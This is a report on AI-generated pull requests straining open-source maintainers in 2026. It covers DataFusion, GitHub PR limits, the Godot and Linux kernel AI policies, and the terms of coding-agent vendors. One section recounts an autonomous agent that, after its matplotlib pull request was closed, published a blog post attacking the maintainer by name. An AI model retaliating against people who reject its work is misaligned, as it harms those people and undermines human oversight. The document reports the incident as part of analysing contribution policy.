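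Bug fixes may be an exception. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that about 70 percent of the follow-up fixes came from the same agent as the original pull request. But a fix counts as the agent's even if a person found the bug, worked out its cause and told the agent what to change, so the figure doesn't show that agents noticed their own mistakes.

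## Apache DataFusion in 2026: a review queue under AI-generated pull requests

Outsiders opened few of the agentic pull requests in Russo's 2025 data. By the fall of 2026, some popular projects were getting many AI-generated pull requests from outsiders. One was Apache DataFusion, a query engine that developers build into databases and other data software.

Most of the evidence about DataFusion comes from two blog posts by Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers. His colleagues may see things differently, but he links to many of the pull requests and rule changes he describes, so other people can check them.

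*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests over the summer and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500.

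Lamb infers that short prompts to coding agents produced most of the new pull requests, probably with little human review. He can't prove this for any particular pull request, but it is hard to see how a person could have looked closely at 500 changes. He also thinks most of the people involved meant well. A prompt such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" sounds helpful to the person typing it.

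The project already had guidelines on AI use. In an early 2026 report to the Apache Software Foundation, the maintainers wrote that the guidelines seemed to be working well and that they were seeing fewer "AI dumps", although more pull requests needed review. The guidelines didn't prevent the surge in the fall.

In *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026), a member of the group that sorts incoming changes for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, described pressure similar to DataFusion's.

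### The cost of reviewing a cheap change

A person can start an agent with one sentence, but the reviewer then has to work out what problem the change addresses, whether anybody has that problem, and whether the solution fits the rest of the system. Lamb says much of the AI-generated code he sees is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or hides a symptom without fixing its cause. Tests seldom catch these faults, which he says are often found in people's code too.

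Reviewers also spend time on changes they end up rejecting:

> review time per merged change = review time per pull request / merge rate

Suppose every review takes 20 minutes. If 32 percent of pull requests are merged, reviewers spend 20 / 0.32, or about 63, minutes per merged change. If 70 percent are merged, they spend about 29 minutes. The merge rates are roughly those that researchers found for Greenkeeper and Dependabot, and the 20 minutes is hypothetical, so these figures don't describe DataFusion. At 20 minutes each, though, the 12 pull requests that one account opened in under three hours would take four hours to review.

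The calculation treats time spent on a rejected change as wasted, which used to be less true. A maintainer who explained to a newcomer why a change was wrong might get a better one the next week, and perhaps a new maintainer in a few years. Lamb now often gets what look like unedited AI replies within minutes of commenting. He learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors do either. He could also give his comments directly to an agent.

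### What effort used to show

Before coding agents, anyone who wanted to change DataFusion had to learn the codebase, the Rust programming language and the project's procedures. Lamb took this effort as evidence of commitment and felt he owed the person a review in return. People who didn't care about DataFusion rarely went to so much trouble. This kept the number of pull requests near what reviewers could handle, though nobody had designed it as a filter. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about open source in general.

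A plausible pull request is now weak evidence that its author will answer questions, revise the code or still be around when it breaks. In October, Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, listed the pull requests he would review first instead:

- Those from people who use the software, because they know which changes are useful and have a reason to get them right.
- Those from previous contributors, whose work he already knows.
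- Those that other contributors have approved.
- Those from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history in other projects.

Most of these criteria replace evidence from the code with evidence about the person. They also reverse Lamb's earlier practice of putting newcomers first, which he did because the project needed more programmers and teaching them was an investment. Later, there was more code than anyone could review. Longtime contributors were waiting weeks for him, and large projects, such as improving how DataFusion combines tables, were making less progress than he wanted. He admits that newcomers need a track record to get the reviews that would give them one.

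Afroz and colleagues suggest looking for "proof of engagement". A contributor might explain why a change is needed, which alternatives failed and how the code works, then respond sensibly to review. This is fairer to newcomers because it doesn't depend on their track record. But an agent can also write a convincing explanation, and Afroz and colleagues leave open how quickly agents will learn to pass such checks. Real use of the software seems harder to fake, particularly if the contributor can show the failure that led to the fix.

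### What DataFusion changed

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Contributors without write access may have at most three open pull requests, not counting drafts | No figures, but Lamb finds it easier to see what contributors consider important |
| The AI policy tells agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight | Maintainers close unsupervised ones sooner |
| A script identifies "prolific authors", and maintainers close their pull requests if they ignore comments or reply with unedited AI output | None |
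| Most tests on a contributor's pull request run in the contributor's own copy of the repository | Delays fell from more than seven hours on some days to minutes |
| Lamb requests changes much more often, even on pull requests that others have approved | Some much smaller changes |

The clearest result of the change to testing is that Apache's shared machines no longer have to run the full tests on every speculative change. The total amount of computing doesn't fall, since most of it now comes out of contributors' GitHub allowances. According to Apache DataFusion's contributor guide, the project still runs the complete tests on the combined code just before merging, so a contributor's passing result doesn't replace the project's own.

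Lamb gives three examples of what requesting changes achieved. One pull request had long, obscure comments. He asked the author to read the comments and rewrite them in their own words, and after a few rounds the code had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and the merged version made it much clearer what the change did. Lamb chose these examples, and he doesn't say how many other requests led to no improvement.

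In the third example, several contributors had sent patches to change how DataFusion handles subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for one kind of query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design. A reviewer who looked at each patch separately could easily have approved them all.

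Lamb also reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly because a coding agent approved them. He compensates for some of this by reviewing approved changes again before the merge, but the project was already short of his time.

Under another sensible rule in the contributor guide, an automated process turns a pull request back into a draft after 14 days without activity if it has failing tests, merge conflicts or an unanswered request for changes. A pull request that is only waiting for a reviewer stays in the queue. Stale bot doesn't make this distinction, and DataFusion also uses a stale rule, with the usual waiting periods. However, drafts don't count toward the limit of three, so a contributor who neglects three pull requests for two weeks may be able to open three more.

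When Lamb wrote on December 1, the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and he didn't expect that to change, though it might have climbed faster without the new rules. He gives no figures for merge rates, review times or later bugs, so his account is much better evidence of the problem than of how well the project solved it.

### GitHub's pull request limits

DataFusion's limit works like a setting that GitHub (2026) introduced on June 17. Maintainers choose how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must close one, or get one merged, before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access. In August, GitHub let organizations apply one limit to all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

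Pull requests that Copilot or another agent opens count toward the user's limit, so people can't get around the limit by having an agent open them from its own account. The rule treats the agent's output as the user's responsibility, though it doesn't require anyone to explain the agent's code.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that a limit makes contributors decide which of their changes deserve a review. Its evidence is favorable comments from maintainers of three projects. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said it was easier to want to look at a pull request when he knew its author hadn't just opened five or ten bad ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, said the limit let the project keep accepting outside work at a level it could handle. Motivation matters when reviewers are volunteers, but GitHub chose these comments and published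 no before-and-after figures. The post also reports that developers merged 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and now merge over 90 million. These figures count only pull requests that somebody wanted, so they are little evidence about the unwanted ones.

A limit on open pull requests doesn't limit how many a person can submit in a day. If maintainers close each bad pull request after six hours, somebody with a limit of three could open 12 a day. Closing them faster would let that person open even more.

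Many unwanted pull requests also come from people who send only one. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 that maintainers had flagged as "slop", a slang term for low-quality AI output. They came from 1,074 authors, and the typical author had sent just one. A per-account limit would help with the account that opened 12 in an afternoon, but it would not stop people who open only one, or someone who sends one to each of several hundred projects. GitHub says it is exploring ways to address that last case.

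### Stricter rules in Godot

Godot, an open-source game engine, restricts what newcomers can submit. Under rules announced on June 30 in the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), people with three or fewer merged pull requests need explicit permission to propose a new feature or a major reorganization of the code, but they can still submit bug fixes and documentation. The foundation also announced a ban on autonomous agents, AI-generated text in discussions (except machine translation) and the use of AI for substantial pieces of code. Contributors must disclose smaller uses of AI.

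The foundation admits that Godot was short of reviewers before AI made the problem worse. Like Lamb, it finds reviewing demoralizing when the advice goes to a machine rather than a possible future maintainer.

The permission rule would make sense even if nobody used AI. A maintainer can turn down a two-paragraph proposal in a few minutes, whereas turning down a finished feature takes longer and wastes more of the contributor's work. The ban on AI-written code is harder to defend, because it also excludes good code from people who understand it.

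*What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes a small bug fix that Miguel de Icaza sent to Godot after his team had used it in production. He disclosed that he had used AI, and the project rejected the fix under its rules. It was one of roughly 60 to 80 improvements in his team's own copy of Godot, where the others may now stay. He argues that such a ban punishes honest contributors and encourages the rest to keep quiet about using AI. In the data from Raskin and colleagues, only 14 percent of authors disclosed AI use when they opened a flagged pull request. This suggests that a rule relying on disclosure will miss much of the AI use, though it doesn't show that bans cause concealment.

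De Icaza's experience as a maintainer has also been much happier than Lamb's. He maintains SwiftTerm, a library for adding a command-line terminal to an app, and estimates that about 80 percent of its pull requests involve AI. The first AI-written fixes he saw were mostly wrong, but over the past year the fixes have come close to what he wants. Before he reads a patch, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it. They often find design flaws that would take him hours to trace, and he passes these on to the contributor or fixes them himself.

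De Icaza sees each pull request as proof that a real user ran into a problem. This may be the main difference between SwiftTerm and DataFusion. People probably come to SwiftTerm because something in their own app doesn't work, while an agent told to look for bugs in open-source projects is more likely to choose a famous one like DataFusion. De Icaza also pays for the AI reviews and makes the final decisions himself, which he acknowledges is harder in a project as large as Godot. He doesn't report how many of the pull requests he merges.

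### Projects that write their own changes

Some projects no longer accept code from outsiders. Since February, GitHub has let maintainers turn off pull requests or limit them to approved collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into a bug report or a discussion. If the project wants the change, the maintainers have their own agents write it. The drawing toolkit tldraw also refuses outside pull requests.

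This makes some sense because, when an agent will write the code either way, an outsider often helps most by describing the problem. Maintainers also know how their own agents work. Lars Grammel, an engineer at the software company Vercel, says his team has come to trust particular agent setups because they have a good record on particular kinds of bugs. Such a record gives maintainers a better basis for deciding how much to trust the code than they have with a pull request from an unknown agent with unknown instructions. When maintainers run the agent themselves, it is also clear who launched it.

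Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June. The company set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes, with a person making the final merge. Four weeks later, it reported that these agents wrote 25 to 35 percent of merged pull requests and closed 70 to 80 percent of issues. Vercel's figures don't show how many of the closed issues were solved. One useful safeguard comes from Astro, a web framework, whose system asks the user who reported a bug to confirm that the agent's fix works before a maintainer looks at it.

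Afroz and colleagues warn that closing a project to outsiders can become a "rigidity trap", in which the project looks healthy for years because its current maintainers are coping, but nobody is learning to replace them. Lamb is less worried about the loss of teaching, arguing that beginners can now learn faster from AI tools than from overworked maintainers. That may be true of programming in general, but people learn how a particular project makes decisions mainly by taking part in them. A project that accepts only bug reports gives outsiders few chances to take part.

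### Is it fair to filter by sender?

Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026) reports that since October 28, maintainers on GitHub have been able to exempt people from pull request limits based on account age or past contributions. It calls filtering by sender "a tax on newcomers".

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" in their titles or labels, removed the false matches and read the discussions. The 1,786 pull requests they kept came from only 76 repositories. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May. Projects closed 98 percent of the flagged pull requests without merging them, typically within about six hours.

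These were some of the reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing them. A pull request could have more than one.

| Reason | All projects | Without the two largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
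| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Didn't fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 40 |

Only about a quarter of the pull requests, 439, were closed without a stated reason, although Raskin and colleagues write that most were. More than three-quarters of the 439 came from two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the command-line library Click, which together supplied 42 percent of the whole sample. An author's profile or an unexplained "looks AI" was a stated reason for at most 15 percent, including cases that bots handled. Some of the unexplained closures may have had the same basis.

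Because the study starts from the maintainers' labels, it can't show how many genuine newcomers they misjudged. The researchers find it partly reassuring that only 4 percent of the contributors protested, but a beginner whose first pull request is closed within hours may leave without protesting. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among 15 maintainers, one of whom had told a contributor that their work looked AI-generated, when the contributor had written it themselves the night before.

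Afroz and colleagues studied 294 popular projects and compared 2025 with a prediction based on the previous two years. People who contributed only once had a merge rate 18 percent lower than expected, or about nine percentage points. Their changes may have been worse, or maintainers may have become less patient with strangers. The projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than expected, but only about 25 of these came from one-time contributors, so keeping one-time contributors out would have saved little work that year. The study counted anyone who submitted at least two items to a project as recurring, including someone whose agent opened 12 in an afternoon, so the other contributors weren't all trusted regulars.

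Filtering by sender can appear to work even when it loses good contributions. Suppose a project gets 100 pull requests, 32 of them worth merging, and each review takes 20 minutes. The maintainers ignore new accounts, which removes 42 bad pull requests and eight good ones. They now spend 1,000 minutes reviewing 50 pull requests and merge 24, so the review time per merged change falls from 63 minutes to 42. But the project has lost a quarter of the good changes and perhaps eight future contributors. The maintainers would see the loss if they reviewed a random sample of the ignored pull requests.

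A good record doesn't prove good intentions either. Wasser has heard of agent accounts that build trust with valid contributions and then do something harmful. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases in the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks came from developer accounts that people already trusted.

Maintainers can reduce the unfairness by first rejecting pull requests for reasons that apply equally to everyone, such as failed builds and duplicates. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73 percent said they were likely to tighten automated checks, and 39 percent said they were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement. But these checks won't catch the working code for unnecessary features that Lamb complains about. If there are still more pull requests than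 anyone can read, reviewing them in order of arrival favors the people whose agents submit the most.

Some preference for known contributors therefore seems justified, particularly if it only affects who gets reviewed first. The criterion still matters. Newcomers to Godot can pass its threshold by getting four bug fixes or documentation improvements merged, which also helps the project, whereas someone with a new GitHub account can only wait to meet an age requirement.

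## AI contribution policies: making a named person answer for the code

Many projects besides Godot and DataFusion now have written rules about AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies for contributors in 245, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281. They searched for keywords in only a few standard files, so they probably missed rules kept elsewhere.

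Most of these policies allow AI but expect a person to take responsibility for the result. Robles and German (2026) write in *You can contribute if you* that projects want to protect maintainers' scarce attention, keep somebody accountable and preserve ways for newcomers to learn.

### What the policies require

Hora and colleagues classified every policy along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Policies that address it | Position |
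|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 276 (98.2%) | 234 permit or encourage AI, 42 forbid it |
| Communication, such as review comments | 119 (42.3%) | 41 permit or encourage AI, 78 forbid it |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 88 (31.3%) | 47 permit or encourage AI, 41 forbid it |
| Human involvement | 198 (70.5%) | 189 require a high level, 9 a medium or low one |
| Disclosure of AI use | 150 (53.4%) | 137 require it, 13 make it optional |
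| Accountability | 122 (43.4%) | All 122 make the contributor responsible |

Most of the policies (189, or 67.3 percent) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing the code, testing it and answering questions about it. A rare exception is the Gemini Voyager project, where contributors "do not need to fully understand every line" an agent writes.

None of the 281 policies exempts contributors, and the 43.4 percent figure probably understates how many projects expect contributors to take responsibility. A contributor who must be ready to explain every line has a duty to answer for the code, even if the policy doesn't use a word like "responsible".

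The same survey counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. Of these, 91 let maintainers close the pull request with little or no review, 39 let them ban or block the user, and 26 forbid autonomous agents. Some policies therefore include the possible consequences that Bovens considers essential to accountability.

Projects are still working out these rules. Hora and colleagues also followed 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Projects created 84 of them in 2026 and had revised about half of the 92 by the end of the summer. Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files clearly explained the change. Of those 31, eight tightened quality controls, seven concerned disclosure, five concerned accountability, and five just made the policy easier to find.

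In May, two of the same researchers had published a smaller study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), which found 118 policies in 1,000 repositories. Of these policies, 51 percent required disclosure, compared with 48.8 percent in the later study, and 74 percent required human involvement, compared with 67.3 percent.

These differences don't show that projects relaxed their rules over the summer. The later study included less popular repositories, the 36 additional organizations, and configuration files that mainly guide coding agents. It also sorted human involvement into three levels, while the earlier study recorded only whether a policy required it.

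The difference in disclosure is too small to mean much. It would have disappeared if the researchers had counted six more of the 281 policies as requiring disclosure, and some cases were hard to classify. One of the May study's examples of required disclosure is a policy from Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, that begins "We encourage disclosure". In a test of the later classification, two researchers working separately disagreed on 18 of 180 decisions.

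The share of policies that allow AI rose from 78 to 83 percent, but the categories changed too. The May study's category was policies that "discourage" AI, which included Mastodon's statement that it generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted contributions, while the later study counted only policies that forbid it. A reliable measure of the trend would have to follow the same projects over time.

### What contributors have to disclose

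Many disclosure rules apply only if AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work, or if the contributor used it "meaningfully". Suppose a contributor fixes a date library. An agent writes the 12 lines that decide which years are leap years, and she writes 300 lines of tests and documentation. The agent wrote only 4 percent of the lines, but those lines are the most likely to break something. She could honestly consider the agent's part too small to disclose, and a maintainer could sincerely accuse her of hiding it.

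Godot tries to be more precise by presuming that code changes under 15 lines are trivial, which would exempt the leap-year code if that were the whole change. But its definition of substantial code also depends on complexity, the area of the codebase and the contributor's experience, so contributors still have to use their judgment.

Other projects have contributors choose from three levels of AI use. In the image-processing library Kornia, the levels are human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Kornia acknowledges in its policy that the line between the last two is unclear, and promises not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one. This seems sensible, because contributors have less reason to hide AI use if they won't be punished for an honest mistake.

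Projects also disagree on where to put the disclosure, so a contributor who follows one project's rule could break another's. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, requires a line in the commit message that names the agent and model. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, requires contributors to remove any line that credits AI as a co-author. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, requires disclosure but forbids such lines in commits, according to a message on the Linux kernel mailing list that quotes the news site LWN.net.

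### A ban, a disclosure rule and the Linux kernel's sign-off

Typst, a typesetting system, bans AI-written code. Contributors must write changes themselves and submit them as their own, and maintainers refuse any that they discover AI wrote. The rule relies on contributors coming to understand the code by writing it. Fifteen of the 281 policies, including that of the programming language Zig, go further and forbid AI in contributions of any kind.

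Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI-assisted contributions under strict conditions. Contributors must name the tool, state how much it did and fully understand all the code. Anyone who can't explain the change "without the aid of AI tools" should not contribute. The contributor who discloses the AI use is also the person maintainers will question. Those who submit bad AI-generated work go on a public list that blocks their future contributions, and other projects can use the list too. This penalty is heavier than a closed pull request and would be particularly unfair to anyone maintainers wrongly suspected of using AI.

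Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, email patches to one another instead of opening pull requests on GitHub. They end each patch with a "Signed-off-by" line containing their name. By adding it, they agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own lines, so the finished commit usually names several people.

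The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only a human to add this line. The human must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the license and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant looking for bugs must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write and test a fix, and report anything it couldn't check. It then leaves the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

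The document lists no penalty for breaking these rules, although it warns that maintainers may ignore a bug report if nobody has reproduced the bug. The rules grew out of a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025. Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for them, promised to write them down but did not commit to enforcing them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

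### Why the kernel dropped its AI tag

The kernel's rules originally also required an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model. One developer recalled on the mailing list that the name was meant to help find affected code if a court ruled against a particular model, or if a model proved prone to certain security faults. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that model names were free advertising for proprietary software companies and added little useful information. The required line became "Assisted-by: LLM".

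That month, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line because not everyone used it and nobody was sure what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, objected. He wanted to know when a patch "needs to be evaluated differently" because a person hadn't written it alone, though he didn't care about statistics or model names.

By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of 18,533 commits in the upcoming version carried the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it.

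A tag that most people leave out can mislead reviewers. Suppose AI helped with 30 percent of commits and contributors tagged only a third of those. Of every 100 commits, 10 would have the tag, and 20 of the other 90 would also involve AI. A maintainer who assumed that untagged commits were made without AI would be wrong about more than a fifth of them.

By early November, the requirement had disappeared from the kernel's documentation. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was created, according to an LWN.net report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Developers at the 2026 meeting suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. This would help reviewers, but cover letters don't become part of the commit. LPAR objects that if terrible defects appear later, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI introduced them. This is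 a loss, though a smaller one than if contributors had used the tag consistently.

During the October discussion, the kernel developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needs clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied sharply that he opposes restricting tools at all. He thinks developers need to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

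Torvalds's position is easier to enforce than a ban or a disclosure rule, which requires maintainers to know how somebody wrote the code. If submitters are responsible whether or not they used AI, maintainers only have to show that the patch is bad. This also avoids accusations based on guesswork. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, by contrast rejects pull requests on "suspicion of undisclosed AI usage", and the AgenTag results showed that even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many human contributors.

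### Does a signature mean that somebody understands the code?

A named person gives maintainers somebody to question and, if necessary, exclude. They had no such person when Repairnator submitted patches under the name Luc Esape. But a contributor who signs the Developer Certificate of Origin is certifying the right to submit the code. Signing takes a second and doesn't show that the signer read the patch, just as a GitHub approval doesn't show what the reviewer understood.

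Maintainers can test whether contributors understand their code by asking questions about it. The policy of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read all AI-generated material before asking for a review and to be able to answer questions about it. But a contributor who hasn't read the code can paste the question into an agent and send back its answer, as Lamb suspects people do at DataFusion. This may be one reason the policies are much stricter about communication than about code. Many projects accept an agent's code but don't want the agent to explain it, because its explanation doesn't show that a person understands the code.

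Asking questions also takes time. If DataFusion's maintainers spent five minutes questioning the author of each of their 500 open pull requests, that would take about 42 hours before they reviewed any code. The testing framework Vitest uses a quicker method. Its maintainers label submissions that seem fully automated, and the project closes them after three days unless a real person responds. The rule resembles stale bot's, except that a person first decides which submissions it applies to.

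Exclusion works best against people who want to come back. An established Linux contributor has a reputation to lose, and an employee who is banned may be unable to do their job. Someone who sends one pull request to each of several hundred projects loses almost nothing when one of them bans the account. A shared list like Ghostty's could deter such people more, but it would also spread any mistake from one project to the others.

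There is little evidence on whether people follow these policies. The low use of the kernel's tag suggests that many contributors didn't follow its disclosure rule, and few authors in Raskin and colleagues' sample had disclosed AI use. Disclosure was also rare before most of these policies existed. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) found explicit mentions of AI use in only 156 of more than 250,000 repositories. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) concludes that attribution is strategic communication, not simple transparency, so developers who do credit AI may be managing how others see them.

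Policies may still help. Hora and colleagues summarize a study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich of 385 policies, which found that adopting a policy brought more disclosure, more engagement from maintainers and richer discussions during review. We would expect more disclosure when a project starts requiring it, and none of these results shows that contributors understood their code better or that fewer bad changes got through.

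### When an agent acts without a person

In February 2026, an autonomous agent using the account name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request because the project bans agents from interacting with it directly. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name.

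Days after its first pull request, the same account sent another to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy had adopted an AI policy only weeks earlier, but had written it on the assumption that a human would be operating the tool. Someone complained on the project's mailing list that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing".

Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, use the incident to compare the policies of six organizations. They scored each from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainers' workload. LLVM came first with 20 points out of 30. Matplotlib and the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports cloud software, had 18 each, SymPy had 12, the Apache Software Foundation 10 and the Linux Foundation 7. (The last is an umbrella organization whose guidance is separate from the kernel's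 rule.)

The totals combine policies with different purposes. Apache and the Linux Foundation each scored 4 for licensing and 0 for oversight, because their guidance is mainly meant to prevent legal trouble. SymPy and matplotlib wrote their policies mainly to protect reviewers, so they did well on oversight and scored only 1 for licensing. The scores are also the researchers' own judgments, and they recommend that independent coders repeat the scoring. LLVM got full marks for oversight partly because, according to Manita and Amari, contributors must answer questions without consulting the AI, but the passage they quote requires only that contributors be able to answer.

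Only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly addressed autonomous agents. The other four projects' policies held "the contributor" responsible but did not cover the possibility that there might be no human contributor. Manita proposed adding a rule on agents to SymPy's policy, but the project closed the proposal without merging it, and the related issue was still open in early May.

The missing rule mattered less than the scores might suggest, since SymPy rejected the agent's pull request anyway. A ban lets maintainers close such a pull request without arguing about it, but it doesn't identify who launched the agent, and it didn't stop the attack on Shambaugh. Some projects now address agents directly. The contributor guide for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instructs any fully autonomous agent to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. This takes maintainers almost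 no effort, but it works only if the agent reads and obeys the instruction.

### Wikipedia approves bots before they run

Wikipedia decided who is responsible for a bot long before coding agents existed. The English-language edition's bot policy usually requires a person to apply for permission before running a bot. The application describes what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will supervise it. Other editors can comment, and a member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, typically allows a short trial. If the trial edits look good and the task has support, the group approves the bot for that task. A completely new task usually needs another application.

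The bot's page must identify its operator, who remains responsible for its edits. The operator has to respond to complaints and repair any damage the bot causes. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions, runs without approval or does something outside its approved task.

Most code projects require much less before someone uses an agent to contribute. They usually have no application, trial or record of a named operator. A few require approval before a pull request, but that approval covers the proposed change, not the software or the person running it. GitHub's terms make the owner of a machine account responsible for it, but maintainers may not know who the owner is, as happened with crabby-rathbun.

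The difference makes sense because a Wikipedia bot's edits go live immediately, while a pull request changes nothing until a maintainer merges it. Wikipedia editors therefore need to catch problems before a bot starts running. Maintainers had little need to approve the sender as well, as long as they could keep up with the pull requests. Now an agent can take up hours of their time even if they reject everything it submits, so a check before the first submission looks more worthwhile.

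Wikipedia's system would be hard to copy in full because volunteers have to read the applications and still detect unapproved bots. A short trial also reveals more about a bot that repeats one task than about an agent whose next change may be completely different. A project could instead approve the operator, limit the agent to a few open pull requests, and withdraw permission if the operator stopped answering questions. Maintainers would then know in advance whom to contact if something went wrong.

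## Cursor and GitHub Copilot: who approves a change and who answers for it

Contribution policies determine who answers to a project for a change. Companies that sell coding agents also assign responsibility through the terms their customers accept. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026.

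Customers generally get the rights to the code, along with responsibility for whether it is correct and legal. For example, OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the output and require them to evaluate it. The companies differ more in how much risk they keep. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects some business customers against claims over its output, but not if they ignored or disabled the relevant safety features.

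Treude argues that these terms treat delegating work to an agent as just another way of using a tool. The same clause covers a developer who accepts one suggested line and one who lets an agent change 30 files overnight and sees almost none of the work. Treude suggests attaching responsibility to particular steps, such as approving a plan or merging a change.

### One Copilot change, step by step

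Farrag and Saber took up that suggestion. They archived 121 documents, including the product documentation for four tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven companies. They divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the code, and asked five questions about them:

- Who has the authority to act?
- Who carried out the action, and under whose name?
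- Who has to check the work, and does anything force them to?
- Whom do the terms make responsible for the consequences?
- What record remains?

They call the result the Accountability Event Map. Suppose a developer assigns Copilot the leap-year bug from the earlier examples. According to the map, the change would go through these events:

| Event | What happens | What stays on record |
|---|---|---|
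| Task assignment | A developer with write access assigns the bug to Copilot | The assignment |
| Plan | Copilot writes a plan, which she can read but needn't approve | The plan, in the session |
| Authorship | Copilot writes and commits the code | A signed commit with a link to the session log |
| Pull request | Copilot opens a draft | The pull request |
| Checks | Someone with write access clicks to let the tests run | The test results |
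| Review | People may read the code and comment | A review, if they submit one |
| Approval | A second developer approves, if the project requires it | A submitted review |
| Merge | A person merges the change | The merge |
| Deployment | Named reviewers let the code go live, if the project requires it | Their approval |

The terms make the user responsible throughout, because they don't distinguish between these events. Farrag and Saber searched the 18 policy documents for words such as "approval" and "commit" and never found one used in its software sense. "Approval" meant things like approving a payment method.

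As with any GitHub approval, these records show who acted, but not whether anyone read the code. GitHub's audit log, a central list of actions that organizations can search, keeps review entries for 180 days and doesn't separate approvals from comments. The pull request's own timeline keeps the reviews and shows which were approvals, so Farrag and Saber seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed the change. The log's limits would hinder an auditor checking thousands of changes, but someone investigating the leap-year bug could open the pull request.

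### An approval from Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, became Grok Build on November 30, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Its terms and its documentation on approvals use the old name.

Cursor's *Terms of Service* make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions", a term that covers all the code and other output the product returns. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that the company added the warning about risks in June 2025. Customers with a separate master agreement, probably including many of the larger companies, have different terms.

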